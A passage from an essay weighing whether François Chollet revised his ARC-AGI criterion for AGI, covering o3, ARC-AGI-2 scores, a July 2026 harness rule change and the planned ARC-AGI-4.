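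The charge that Chollet revised his criterion would be fair if he had used a new version of the benchmark to take back credit he had given for an old one. He didn't do this with o3. Three months later, when ARC Prize launched puzzles that o3 could hardly solve, it still described such systems as having gone from zero to one in fluid intelligence. He came closer with ARC-AGI-2, because his remark that companies had targeted it makes the high scores of 2026 sound less impressive. However, he was applying a rule from June 2024, and ARC Prize had some evidence that Gemini 3 knew the ARC format. He therefore reinterpreted the results on terms he had stated beforehand, though his rule was about training that anticipates the hidden tasks, and "targeting" could mean much less than that.

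Chollet's decision about harnesses in July 2026 also counts in his favour. He agreed to let companies use general settings that preserve a model's reasoning, which made Astra's 99.9% possible. If he had wanted to keep models from passing, he would have kept the stricter rule. The Decoder took the change as an admission that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

ARC-AGI-4 will be a better test of whether Chollet sticks to his criterion. The Algorithmic Bridge says that it isn't due until the first quarter of 2027, and the organisers have said they are exploring open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Few ordinary people would find either easy. If the new version consists of tasks like these, the people with the most practice at making puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI will have stopped making them. By the criterion Chollet set in December 2024,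 that would be a sign that AGI was close or had already arrived. He could say that the organisers had changed direction for some other reason, and show it by producing one more easy puzzle that the best models fail. If he couldn't produce one and still said that AGI was far off, he would have to give up his criterion, which would be a clearer revision than any he has made so far.
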